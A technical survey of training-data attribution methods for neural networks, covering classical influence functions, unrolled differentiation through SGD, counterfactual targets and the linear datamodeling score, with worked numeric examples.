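# Training-data attribution that follows the training run: unrolling, metagradients and the effect of data order

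## Why the finished model is not enough to trace influence

Training-data attribution connects a machine learning model's behaviour to the examples in its training data. Researchers usually want to know how a particular output would differ if some of those examples had been absent. Developers use the answers to find mislabelled data, decide what to train on and work out why a model makes a certain mistake. The answers are also relevant to copyright and to who should be paid for a dataset. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This takes a full training run for each example, so most attribution methods estimate the result without retraining.

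The best-known estimate of influence needs only the finished model. It works very well for simple statistical models but is unreliable for neural networks, mostly because of how their training proceeds.

### Training as a sequence of updates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together form a vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell$, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

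Training repeats that step thousands or millions of times. At each step the algorithm draws a small group of examples, the mini-batch, averages their gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest algorithm of this kind, the update at step $t$ with mini-batch $B_t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t).$$

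An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during the run.

Engineers mostly train large models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second to get the step. To resume an Adam run exactly, an engineer needs both averages as well as the parameters. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the term optimizer state for everything that one update passes to the next. For SGD, this is only the parameters, while for Adam it also includes both averages. The training trajectory is the sequence of these states from the first update to the last.

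The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along its principal directions. A large positive eigenvalue means that even a small move in that direction soon raises the loss sharply, a zero eigenvalue means that the loss is flat there to second order, and a negative one means that the loss curves downwards.

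### The classical influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. Each training example has a data weight, a number that multiplies its loss during training, with 1 for normal use and 0 for removal. A query $f$ is any number measured on the trained model, such as its loss on one test image. The influence function is the derivative of the query with respect to an example's data weight.

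For a model that sits exactly at the minimum $\theta^*$ of the average loss over $n$ examples, this derivative has a closed form. At the minimum the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Take one example away and they no longer cancel, so the minimum moves to wherever the remaining gradients balance again. The curvature determines how far away that is. To first order, removing $z$ changes the query by

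$$f(\theta^*_{-z}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

(The derivative itself has the opposite sign, because removal takes the weight down from 1 to 0.)

The right-hand factor, the example's gradient, is the pull that the example exerts on the parameters. It tends to be large for examples the model fits badly, which is why outliers can have a lot of influence. The left-hand factor, the query's gradient, converts a change in the parameters into a change in the query. The inverse Hessian between them represents what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The example's pull moves the parameters a long way in directions that the other data barely constrain, but only a little in directions they constrain tightly, because curvature there is high and its inverse is small.

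The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, is easy to underrate. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influences on a test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, although many of the harmful images were in fact 7s.

The approximation can be close, as a small example shows. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss on a data point $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is minimized at the mean of the data, and its Hessian is 1. With ten data points whose mean is 5, the formula predicts that removing the value 14 shifts the mean by $(5-14)/10 = -0.9$. The true shift is $-1$.

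On a logistic regression for all ten digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. The correlation was still 0.86 on a small convolutional network that had not converged. This is limited evidence that the formula works on neural networks generally, because the network had only 2,616 parameters. The check also restarted training from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch, which matters a good deal.

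### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached that minimum, and that one fixed dataset defines the loss. Neural-network training routinely violates all three assumptions.

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) points out that practitioners stop early because they want the lowest error on held-out data, not the lowest training loss. At the stopping point, the gradients of the training examples do not sum to zero. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, and inverting one reverses the predicted movement in that direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue. However, *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues,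 2023) reports experiments with ResNet, an image classifier, in which the most negative eigenvalue was about $-5$ while the regularization was of the order of $10^{-4}$. A constant large enough to make that eigenvalue positive would be far larger than the many eigenvalues close to zero and would distort the estimate in those directions. Practitioners therefore often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, and damp that instead.

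Uniqueness fails because modern networks often have more parameters than the data can determine. For example, with two parameters $a$ and $b$ and loss $(a+2b-1)^2$, every point on the line $a+2b=1$ is a perfect solution. The loss is flat along that line, so the Hessian has no inverse. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(0.2, 0.4)$, but from $(1,1)$ it ends at $(0.6, 0.2)$. If the query is the value of $a$, changing the starting point triples the answer even though the data are the same.

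The choice of optimizer matters too. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so from $(0,0)$ it moves both parameters equally, toward $(1/3, 1/3)$. The classical formula does not represent this bias. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring the optimizer can reduce accuracy even in attribution formulas that follow the run. For the language model GPT-2, trained with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a formula derived for SGD had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effect of dropping an example from an update, compared with 0.73 for a formula derived for AdamW.

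Schioppa and colleagues proved that convexity (a bowl-shaped loss) matters less here than people had thought. If training has stopped at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, slightly reweighting the data creates a new such point close by, and the classical formula gives its position to first order. But an actual retraining run may never reach that point. They also proved a bound on how far two runs can drift apart after a small change to the loss. In their experiments, the drift grew until first-order predictions lost accuracy, even with all randomness fixed. The same problem could affect any method based on derivatives, including those that follow the run.

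The assumption of one fixed dataset fails when training has stages. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that trains on one dataset and then on another, as a language model does when it is pretrained and then fine-tuned. Applying the classical formula to an example from the first dataset requires pooling the two datasets and treating the final parameters as optimal for the combined data. They probably are not, because networks partly forget earlier data while learning later data. The formula also doesn't account for which stage came first.

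The formula also leaves out the order of examples within a stage. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two copies of the same training example must therefore receive the same score, regardless of when the run used them. The formula evaluates every gradient at the final parameters, where identical examples have identical gradients, and its other two factors do not depend on the training example.

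The true effects can be very different. If we train the single-number model by SGD, one data point at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1, each update replaces $\theta$ with $0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,x$. A data point used in the last update contributes $0.1\,x$ to the final parameter. The same point would have contributed $0.1\times 0.9^{20}\,x$, or about $0.012\,x$, an eighth as much, if it had been used twenty updates earlier. In real networks the effect need not fade so steadily, because the curvature changes during training, but it still depends on timing. This matters most for large language models, which are often trained with just one pass through their data, so each example is used in only one update.

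### What the formula approximates in a neural network

By 2022 several studies had found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks, and some researchers had concluded that the method was fragile. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question.

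"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" splits the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first three arise because the formula and retraining measure different things. Retraining normally starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. Damping holds the parameters near their trained values. If the model had not converged, further training would change its parameters even with no example removed. The other two parts are errors from the linear approximation and from computing the inverse Hessian product inexactly. Across regression, image and language tasks, the first three parts contributed more to the mismatch than the two errors. For a small transformer language model, the lack of convergence contributed most.

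Bae and colleagues then wrote down the quantity that remains once the three differences go into the definition, and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new prediction on training example $i$ is from the old one. The middle term raises the loss on the example to be removed, and the last term, with damping constant $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Together, the terms make the model worse on the removed example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

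The correlations below come from networks trained on handwritten digits. Each column compares the influence estimates with a different measure of the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
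| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual figures in the first two columns are rough, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Some of that contrast is built in, because the PBRF was defined to include the ways the formula departs from retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is suitable for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and I see no reason to doubt that. It is much less useful for learning how the model would have turned out without the data. Even so, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still uses the PBRF, rather than retraining, as its reference for evaluation.

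Later work gives the classical formula more support. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves, without assuming convexity, that the derivative taken through an SGD run approaches the classical one as training goes on. The proof assumes a suitably shrinking learning rate and convergence to a local minimum, and it leaves out movement along flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In a small regression task, the predictions from the two derivatives reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly mattered. The classical formula is therefore a sensible limit for long runs that converge, but there is much less support for using it on a single pass that stops early.

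Numerical error also explains some of the poor record. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) computed the inverse Hessian product more accurately and got rank correlations with retraining of around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the two steps together raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.6. These results are somewhat at odds with the 2022 finding that solver error was minor, but the two studies measured different things. The later one scored predictions for the removal of whole groups of examples, where the signal is easier to distinguish from the noise of retraining. A more accurate inverse still gives two copies of an example the same score.

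Final-model scores remain in use because they take comparatively little compute. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such scores on GPT-2-type models trained with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact. On average, the top-scoring examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The researchers left out methods that follow the training run, arguing that these scale poorly to many queries.

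Methods that follow the training run differentiate the training trajectory. Ilyas and Engstrom compute the exact derivative through every update of a run with a fixed starting point and data order. SOURCE, introduced by Bae and colleagues in 2024, approximates the derivative from a few checkpoints.

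## Deciding what removal means and how to test a score

Before anyone computes or approximates a derivative through training, they have to say which change it should predict. "The effect of removing an example" could mean the effect on one particular model or on the average model that a training recipe produces, and it could mean removing a single use of the example or all of them. If the learning algorithm gathers its own data, the definition also has to say whether the later data would have changed. Each choice can give a different answer for the same example, and each needs its own test.

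### One model or the average over reruns

Training involves random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data. The seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator, determines these choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. We can therefore ask how one particular model would have turned out without an example, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution, or how removing the example would change models trained by the same recipe on average. A developer investigating a strange answer from a deployed model needs single-model attribution, but one deciding what to include in the next training run needs the average, because nobody has chosen that run's seed yet. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that attribution research often conflates the two.

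The difference limits how accurate a prediction can be. Let $f(w,\xi)$ be the query after training with data weights $w$ and seed $\xi$, and let $\hat f(w)$ be a prediction that does not depend on the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w,\xi))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}_\xi f(w,\xi)\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\xi\, f(w,\xi)}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

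The reducible part of the error is zero when an attribution method predicts the average over seeds exactly. The irreducible part is the variance between seeds, which no method can shrink. Suppose that retraining without an example gives a test loss of 0.50 for half the seeds and 0.54 for the other half. The best single prediction is the average, 0.52, which is wrong by 0.02 for every seed.

Fixing the seed leaves only one possible outcome for each choice of data weights, so the variance is zero and all the remaining error is reducible. The task is still hard because the method has to predict the quirks of one run that an average would smooth out. Ilyas and Engstrom consider single-model attribution the harder problem. A perfect single-model method would also predict the average perfectly if someone ran it for many seeds and averaged the results, but a perfect prediction of the average can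 be wrong about every individual run. Averaging also requires a training run and an attribution for each seed, and it is hard to skip because rankings from one seed often don't carry over to another.

An average can also hide effects, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a third target, the whole distribution of a query's value over reruns. In a small regression task, removing one data point changed the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different data point had the largest effect on the mean. Their approach would be useful to someone who wants training to give repeatable results.

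### One use or every use

Most training runs outside large language models pass through the data several times, so an example contributes to several updates. Removing it from the dataset means setting its data weight to 0 in all of them. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out removes the example from only one update. Hara and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019, and Wang and colleagues named it.

Take a run of $T$ updates in which example $z_j$ appears in mini-batch $B_s$. The altered run is identical up to step $s$, where it leaves out the gradient of $z_j$:

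$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\sum_{i\in B_s,\, i\neq j}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_s).$$

From there it uses the same mini-batches and learning rates as the original run, but starts each update from its own parameters $\theta'_t$. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is the resulting change in the query,

$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T).$$

If the query is a loss, a positive value means that this use of the example helped. The divisor stays at the original batch size, so the other examples in the batch keep the same weight. The remaining examples must also keep their original batches and order. Deleting a line from the data file could shift every later example into a different batch, and the comparison would then mix the effect of removing the example with that of changing the data order.

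A short run of the single-number model shows how the choices differ. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves $\theta$ halfway to the data point. Training on 4, then 2, then 4 again takes $\theta$ to 2, leaves it at 2, and then takes it to 3. Without the first use of the 4, $\theta$ ends at 2.5, and without the last use it ends at 2, so the two uses have effects of $-0.5$ and $-1$. These sum to $-1.5$, but dropping both uses leaves $\theta$ at 1, an effect of $-2$. Adding up the effects of single uses therefore only approximates the effect of removing the example altogether.

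### When the learner shapes its own data

So far we have assumed that removing an example leaves the later mini-batches unchanged. That is reasonable when the dataset existed before training began. It is less reasonable in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm acts, observes a reward and trains on the result, or when a language model is post-trained on its own answers, because an early update also affects which data the learner collects later.

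Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two counterfactuals for a learner that collects its own training data. Both drop an update. Replay then trains on the later data recorded in the original run, while conditional intervention lets the altered learner collect new data.

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses which of two advertisements to show. It keeps an estimated click rate for each, always shows the one with the higher estimate, and moves that estimate halfway to 1 after a click or halfway to 0 after no click. The estimates start at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The program shows A, gets no click, and lowers A's estimate to 0.25, so it shows B next, gets a click, and raises B's to 0.7.

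Now suppose we drop the first update and take the final estimate for B as the query. Under replay, B still receives its recorded click and ends at 0.7, so the first observation appears to have had no effect. But if the program had not lowered its estimate for A, it would have shown A again, and B would have stayed at 0.4. The first observation therefore raised the estimate for B by causing the program to show B.

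Rege expresses the gap as an extra term. Let $c$ range over the possible sequences of later data, let $\dot Q(c)$ be the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the weight on the chosen update, and let $F(c)$ be the final query if $c$ occurs. Then

$$I_{\text{intervention}} = \mathbb{E}\,[I_{\text{replay}}] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c).$$

The sum is zero for a fixed dataset, because the learner cannot change the probabilities. In general it can be large enough to give the two influences opposite signs, which Rege proves can happen even in a problem with two rounds. More replays cannot fix this, because two environments can agree on the result of every possible replay, and on how likely each data sequence originally was, and still respond differently to a changed learner.

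If the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those choices are known, an analyst can estimate the effect of removing an example by reweighting recorded runs according to how much more or less likely a learner trained without it would have been to produce them. This works only if the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the altered one might take. Another option is to train with small steps, which makes replay a good approximation if the action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Rege shows that replay's error then shrinks with the square of the learning rate, whereas the influence of one update generally shrinks only in proportion to the rate. For a model trained on its own outputs with large updates, a replay-based score measures how the model depended on the recorded data, but it may be badly wrong about what would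 have happened without the example.

### The linear datamodeling score

Once the target is settled, the obvious test is to retrain without some data and compare. The standard version is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced as a common measure for attribution methods. It works as follows for one query:

1. Use the attribution method to give every training example a score.
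2. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
3. Retrain on each subset and record the query. If the target is the average, do this with several seeds and take the mean. If it is a single model, keep the original seed.
4. Predict the query for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured result, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

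The reported LDS is usually the average over many queries. In a small case, six training examples have scores $a=3$, $b=2$, $c=1$, $d=0$, $e=-1$ and $f=-2$. The query is the model's confidence in the right answer, and the measured values are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured query | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | 5 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| a, c, e | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
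| b, c, f | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| a, e, f | 0 | 4 | 1.1 | 5 |
| d, e, f | −3 | 5 | 1.3 | 4 |

Four of the five ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. With $M$ subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is $1-6\sum d^2/(M(M^2-1))$, which here gives $1-24/120=0.8$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not change the correlation, so a method can have a high LDS if it orders the subsets well, even if it gets the size of the changes wrong.

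The sum in step 4 also limits what LDS can test. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that LDS evaluates only additive predictions, although quite different patterns of interaction can lead to the same individual scores. Suppose two training documents contain the same fact and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing both erases the fact but removing either one alone has no effect, so no pair of individual scores, added together, can represent all three removals exactly.

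Testing a score by retraining takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues suggest training 100 to 500 models. To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds each, or 10,000 runs for their smallest networks. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes such tests as too computationally demanding to use in practice for tuning an attribution method's settings.

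Even with this many runs, the score can be misleading. If the target is the average, a mean over $R$ seeds still contains some noise, and the noise lowers the correlation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true average and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, the expected result is about

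$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The formula is for the Pearson correlation, but the rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02 in their tests. They measured a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. At these values, with five seeds per subset, a perfect predictor of the average would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but 0.98 with BERT. A low score on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due in large part to the test itself.

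Vary and colleagues also estimate the noise variance, for which two seeds per subset are enough, and subtract it. This let them reproduce five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings. With a second correction, for the bias from using few subsets, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it. Applied to the five subsets in the table, this second correction changes 0.8 to 1.0, which mainly shows that five subsets are far too few.

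### Removing one example, or the most influential ones

Removing a single example and checking the prediction for it is a poor test when the target is an average over seeds. One example among thousands usually changes the model very little, while the variation between seeds remains just as large.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether removing a training image had a detectable effect, using datasets small enough to check every pair of training and test images. They trained with and without each training image, using ten runs and the last five checkpoints of each, and tested whether the difference was distinguishable from zero. With 500 CIFAR-10 training images and varying starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.69, so a typical pair showed no detectable effect. The average was 0.49 when only the batch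 order varied. On 150 images of handwritten digits, it was 0.33 with varying starting parameters and 0.025 with only the batch order varying. A few pairs did show a consistent influence, and Nguyen and colleagues advise using attribution only where such consistency is likely. Each example should matter less in a larger dataset, so detectable effects should be even rarer there.

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. If the effects of individual examples add up and have standard deviation $s$, the result on the query varies between random halves of a dataset of $n$ examples with a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{n}/2$. For 50,000 examples that is about 112 times $s$, while the seed noise stays roughly the same. Consistent with this, Bae and colleagues found that the LDS of every method they tested dropped sharply when the subsets left out only one example. *RL-IF* (2026)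 reports extremely weak signals from single samples in online reinforcement learning and adds a test on 100 subsets of 4,096 samples each, averaged over three seeds.

The objection applies to averages. Fixing the seed removes seed noise, so trajectory-specific leave-one-out is a legitimate reference, as in the GPT-2 comparison by Deng and colleagues. The result may still be hard to predict if small changes grow during the run.

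Tests on random subsets mostly check whether the many small scores are right in total, but people who use attribution often look only at the top of the list. Bae and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They chose 100 test examples that models from five seeds all classified correctly. For each one, they removed the $k$ training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the new models got the test example wrong on average. A good method should flip the prediction with few removals. As a baseline, they removed random examples of the same class, since losing enough of those can also cause an error.

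This test checks whether the top-ranked examples matter jointly. They are often similar to each other, so interactions that a sum of scores leaves out have more effect here than in random subsets. We learn little from the test about the rest of the ranking, or about examples that harm the prediction. It also needs new retraining for each method, up to 1,800 runs with the six values of $k$ that Bae and colleagues used, while LDS can reuse one set of retrained models for every method. The two tests can disagree. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS when the researchers averaged scores over ten models, but it did best at finding examples whose removal flipped predictions.

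### Why published scores are not comparable

Two evaluations can both report "LDS on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9" but measure different things, as those of SOURCE and MAGIC do.

| | SOURCE | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Data removed for each subset | Half, in most tests | 1% in the main result, up to 20% in others |
| Seeds | Average over 5 to 100 | One, fixed |
| Target | The average model | One particular model |
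| Score of a perfect method | Below 1, because some seed noise remains | 1 |

Removing less data tends to raise the score when the seed is fixed and lower it when each run uses a fresh seed. With a fixed seed, a derivative is most accurate for small changes to the data weights, and MAGIC's nearly perfect scores at 1% deletion decline as the deletions grow. With fresh seeds, smaller deletions reduce the signal but not the noise. If effects add up, the variance between subsets is about 25 times smaller for 1% deletions than for random halves. Assuming the same seed noise, the ratio of noise variance to between-subset variance, which Vary and colleagues measured as 3.43, would rise to about 87. By this rough calculation, even a perfect predictor of the average outcome would score only about 0.23 with five seeds per subset and about 0.11 with one.

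Comparisons within one paper are safer, but they can still favor one method. Ilyas and Engstrom scored older methods on the same deletions as MAGIC. Those methods don't represent a particular run's data order, so they are at a disadvantage when the test holds that order fixed. If the test target were an average over seeds, a single-seed MAGIC score would be at a disadvantage. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to choose one target, score both on the same retrained models, and include the compute either method needs for averaging over seeds.

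## Differentiating through stochastic gradient descent step by step

We can use calculus to estimate the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect from the original run alone. We lower the example's weight slightly in one update, work out how that changes the parameters, and follow the change through all the later updates.

### Carrying a small change to the end of training

Suppose that $z_j$ belongs to mini-batch $B_s$, and multiply its gradient in that update by $1-\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original run, and $\varepsilon=1$ removes the example from the update:

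$$\theta_{s+1}(\varepsilon)=\theta_s-\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B_s}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_s)-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta_s)\Big).$$

Let $d_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. Right after the altered update it is

$$d_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta_s).$$

The later updates do not contain $\varepsilon$, but they start from slightly different parameters and so compute slightly different gradients. To first order, a displacement $d_t$ changes the mini-batch gradient by $H_t d_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on $B_t$ at $\theta_t$. Therefore

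$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\eta_t H_t d_t=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,d_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Applying this rule up to the last update and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the unrolled product formula:

$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)\approx\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta_s).$$

In 2019, Hara and colleagues derived an estimate of how the final parameters would change if one example were left out of training, and named this change SGD-influence. The general technique is called unrolled differentiation because it applies the chain rule to the updates written out one after another.

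The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient is computed at the step where training used the example. If the network fit an example poorly early in training, the formula therefore counts the large update the example caused then, even if the finished network fits it perfectly. The learning rate and batch size scale that update.

Each bracket then carries the displacement through one later update. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, it multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\sigma$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=2$, the factor is 0.8, and only about 1% of the displacement is left after 20 updates. In a flat direction, the factor is 1 and the displacement does not change. The displacement grows if the curvature is negative or above $2/\eta$, and in the second case it also changes sign at every step. The curvature in each bracket comes from that update's mini-batch,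 so the brackets show how later data overwrite or preserve the example's effect. The query's gradient converts the remaining displacement into a change in the query.

The classical formula has an inverse Hessian where this one has the product. The inverse-Hessian-vector product can itself be computed with SGD, and Hara and colleagues point out that such a solver also multiplies repeatedly by factors of the form $I-\gamma H$, where $\gamma$ is the solver's step size. But the solver evaluates every Hessian at the final parameters, so it doesn't use the history of the run.

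### Three updates by hand

We return to the single-number model with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. Training starts at $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5, so each update moves $\theta$ halfway to one target $x$.

With targets 4, 0 and 2 in that order, $\theta$ goes to 2, then 1, then 1.5. If we skip the update on target 4, $\theta$ stays at 0 until the last update takes it to 1, so skipping it changes the final $\theta$ by $-0.5$. The formula gives the same result. The gradient $\theta-x$ is $-4$ at the first update, and multiplying it by the learning rate of 0.5 gives $-2$. The Hessian is 1 everywhere, so each of the two later updates multiplies this by $1-0.5$, which gives $-0.5$.

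Reversing the order to 2, 0, 4 moves the parameter to 1, then 0.5, then 2.25. Skipping target 4 leaves it at 0.5, an effect of $-1.75$. The formula gives the same effect because the gradient is $0.5-4=-3.5$, the learning rate halves it to $-1.75$, and no later update shrinks it.

The classical influence function gives $-0.67$ for both orders. The average loss has its minimum at 2, the gradient of target 4 there is $-2$, and dividing by three data points gives $-0.67$. With neural networks, people usually use the parameters where training stopped instead of a true minimum. Here that gives worse estimates, $-0.83$ for the first order and $-0.58$ for the second, so the larger estimate is for the run where the actual effect is smaller.

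### Scoring every example in one backward pass

Carrying a displacement forward takes a separate calculation for each example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by multiplying from the left. During training, their algorithm stores the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples at every update. Afterwards it starts with the vector $u=\nabla f(\theta_T)$ and goes through the updates from last to first:

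1. Load $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $B_t$.
2. Give each example in $B_t$ the score $u^{\top}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t)$. If the example already has a score from a later epoch, add the two.
3. Replace $u$ with $u-\eta_t H_t u$ and go back one update.

At each point, $u$ is the gradient of the query with respect to the parameters just after update $t$. For the run with targets 4, 0 and 2, and with the final parameter itself as the query, the pass looks like this:

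| Update | Target | Parameter before the update | Gradient | $u$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

All three scores agree with what happens if we rerun the updates without the target in question.

Step 3 looks expensive, because the Hessian of a network with 300,000 parameters has 90 billion entries. The algorithm never needs the matrix itself, only its product with $u$, and that product is the gradient of an ordinary number:

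$$H_t u=\nabla_\theta\big(u^{\top}\nabla L_t(\theta)\big)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the mini-batch and $u$ stays fixed during the differentiation. For example, the function $a^2b$ has gradient $(2ab,\,a^2)$. With $u=(1,0)$, the number to differentiate is $2ab$, whose gradient $(2b,\,2a)$ is the first column of the Hessian. Standard machine learning software does this in a few lines, and each Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the time for an ordinary gradient. The whole backward pass therefore takes time roughly proportional to the original training. It scores every training example for one query, and each further query needs another pass.

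### How good the estimate is

The formula is exact in the three-update example because the loss is quadratic. A neural network's Hessian changes as the parameters move, so the formula only approximates the effect of setting $\varepsilon=1$, although it still gives the exact derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$.

Hara and colleagues proved a bound on this error for non-convex losses, assuming a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound is proportional to how fast the Hessian can change, but it grows exponentially with $\sqrt{T}$. Wang and colleagues obtained a bound that does not grow with the length of the run, for a learning rate that decays like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and has a maximum that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neither bound is much help in predicting how accurate the scores will be for a particular network.

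Deng and colleagues retrained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to measure the true effects of single uses of training examples. With a version of the formula adapted to the AdamW optimizer, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.21 at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, 0.29 at $10^{-4}$ and 0.79 at $10^{-5}$. Most of the remaining error came from predicting the change in the parameters, and treating the query as linear added little. The number of remaining updates also mattered, and for uses close to the end of training, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

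Hara and colleagues kept their original tests small enough that they could retrain each model without each example in turn. They drew 200 training examples from each of three datasets: Adult (census records), 20Newsgroups (forum posts about computer hardware) and MNIST images of 1s and 7s. They trained a logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight units, then compared the estimated and true effects on validation loss using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The classical scores needed heavy damping on the network.

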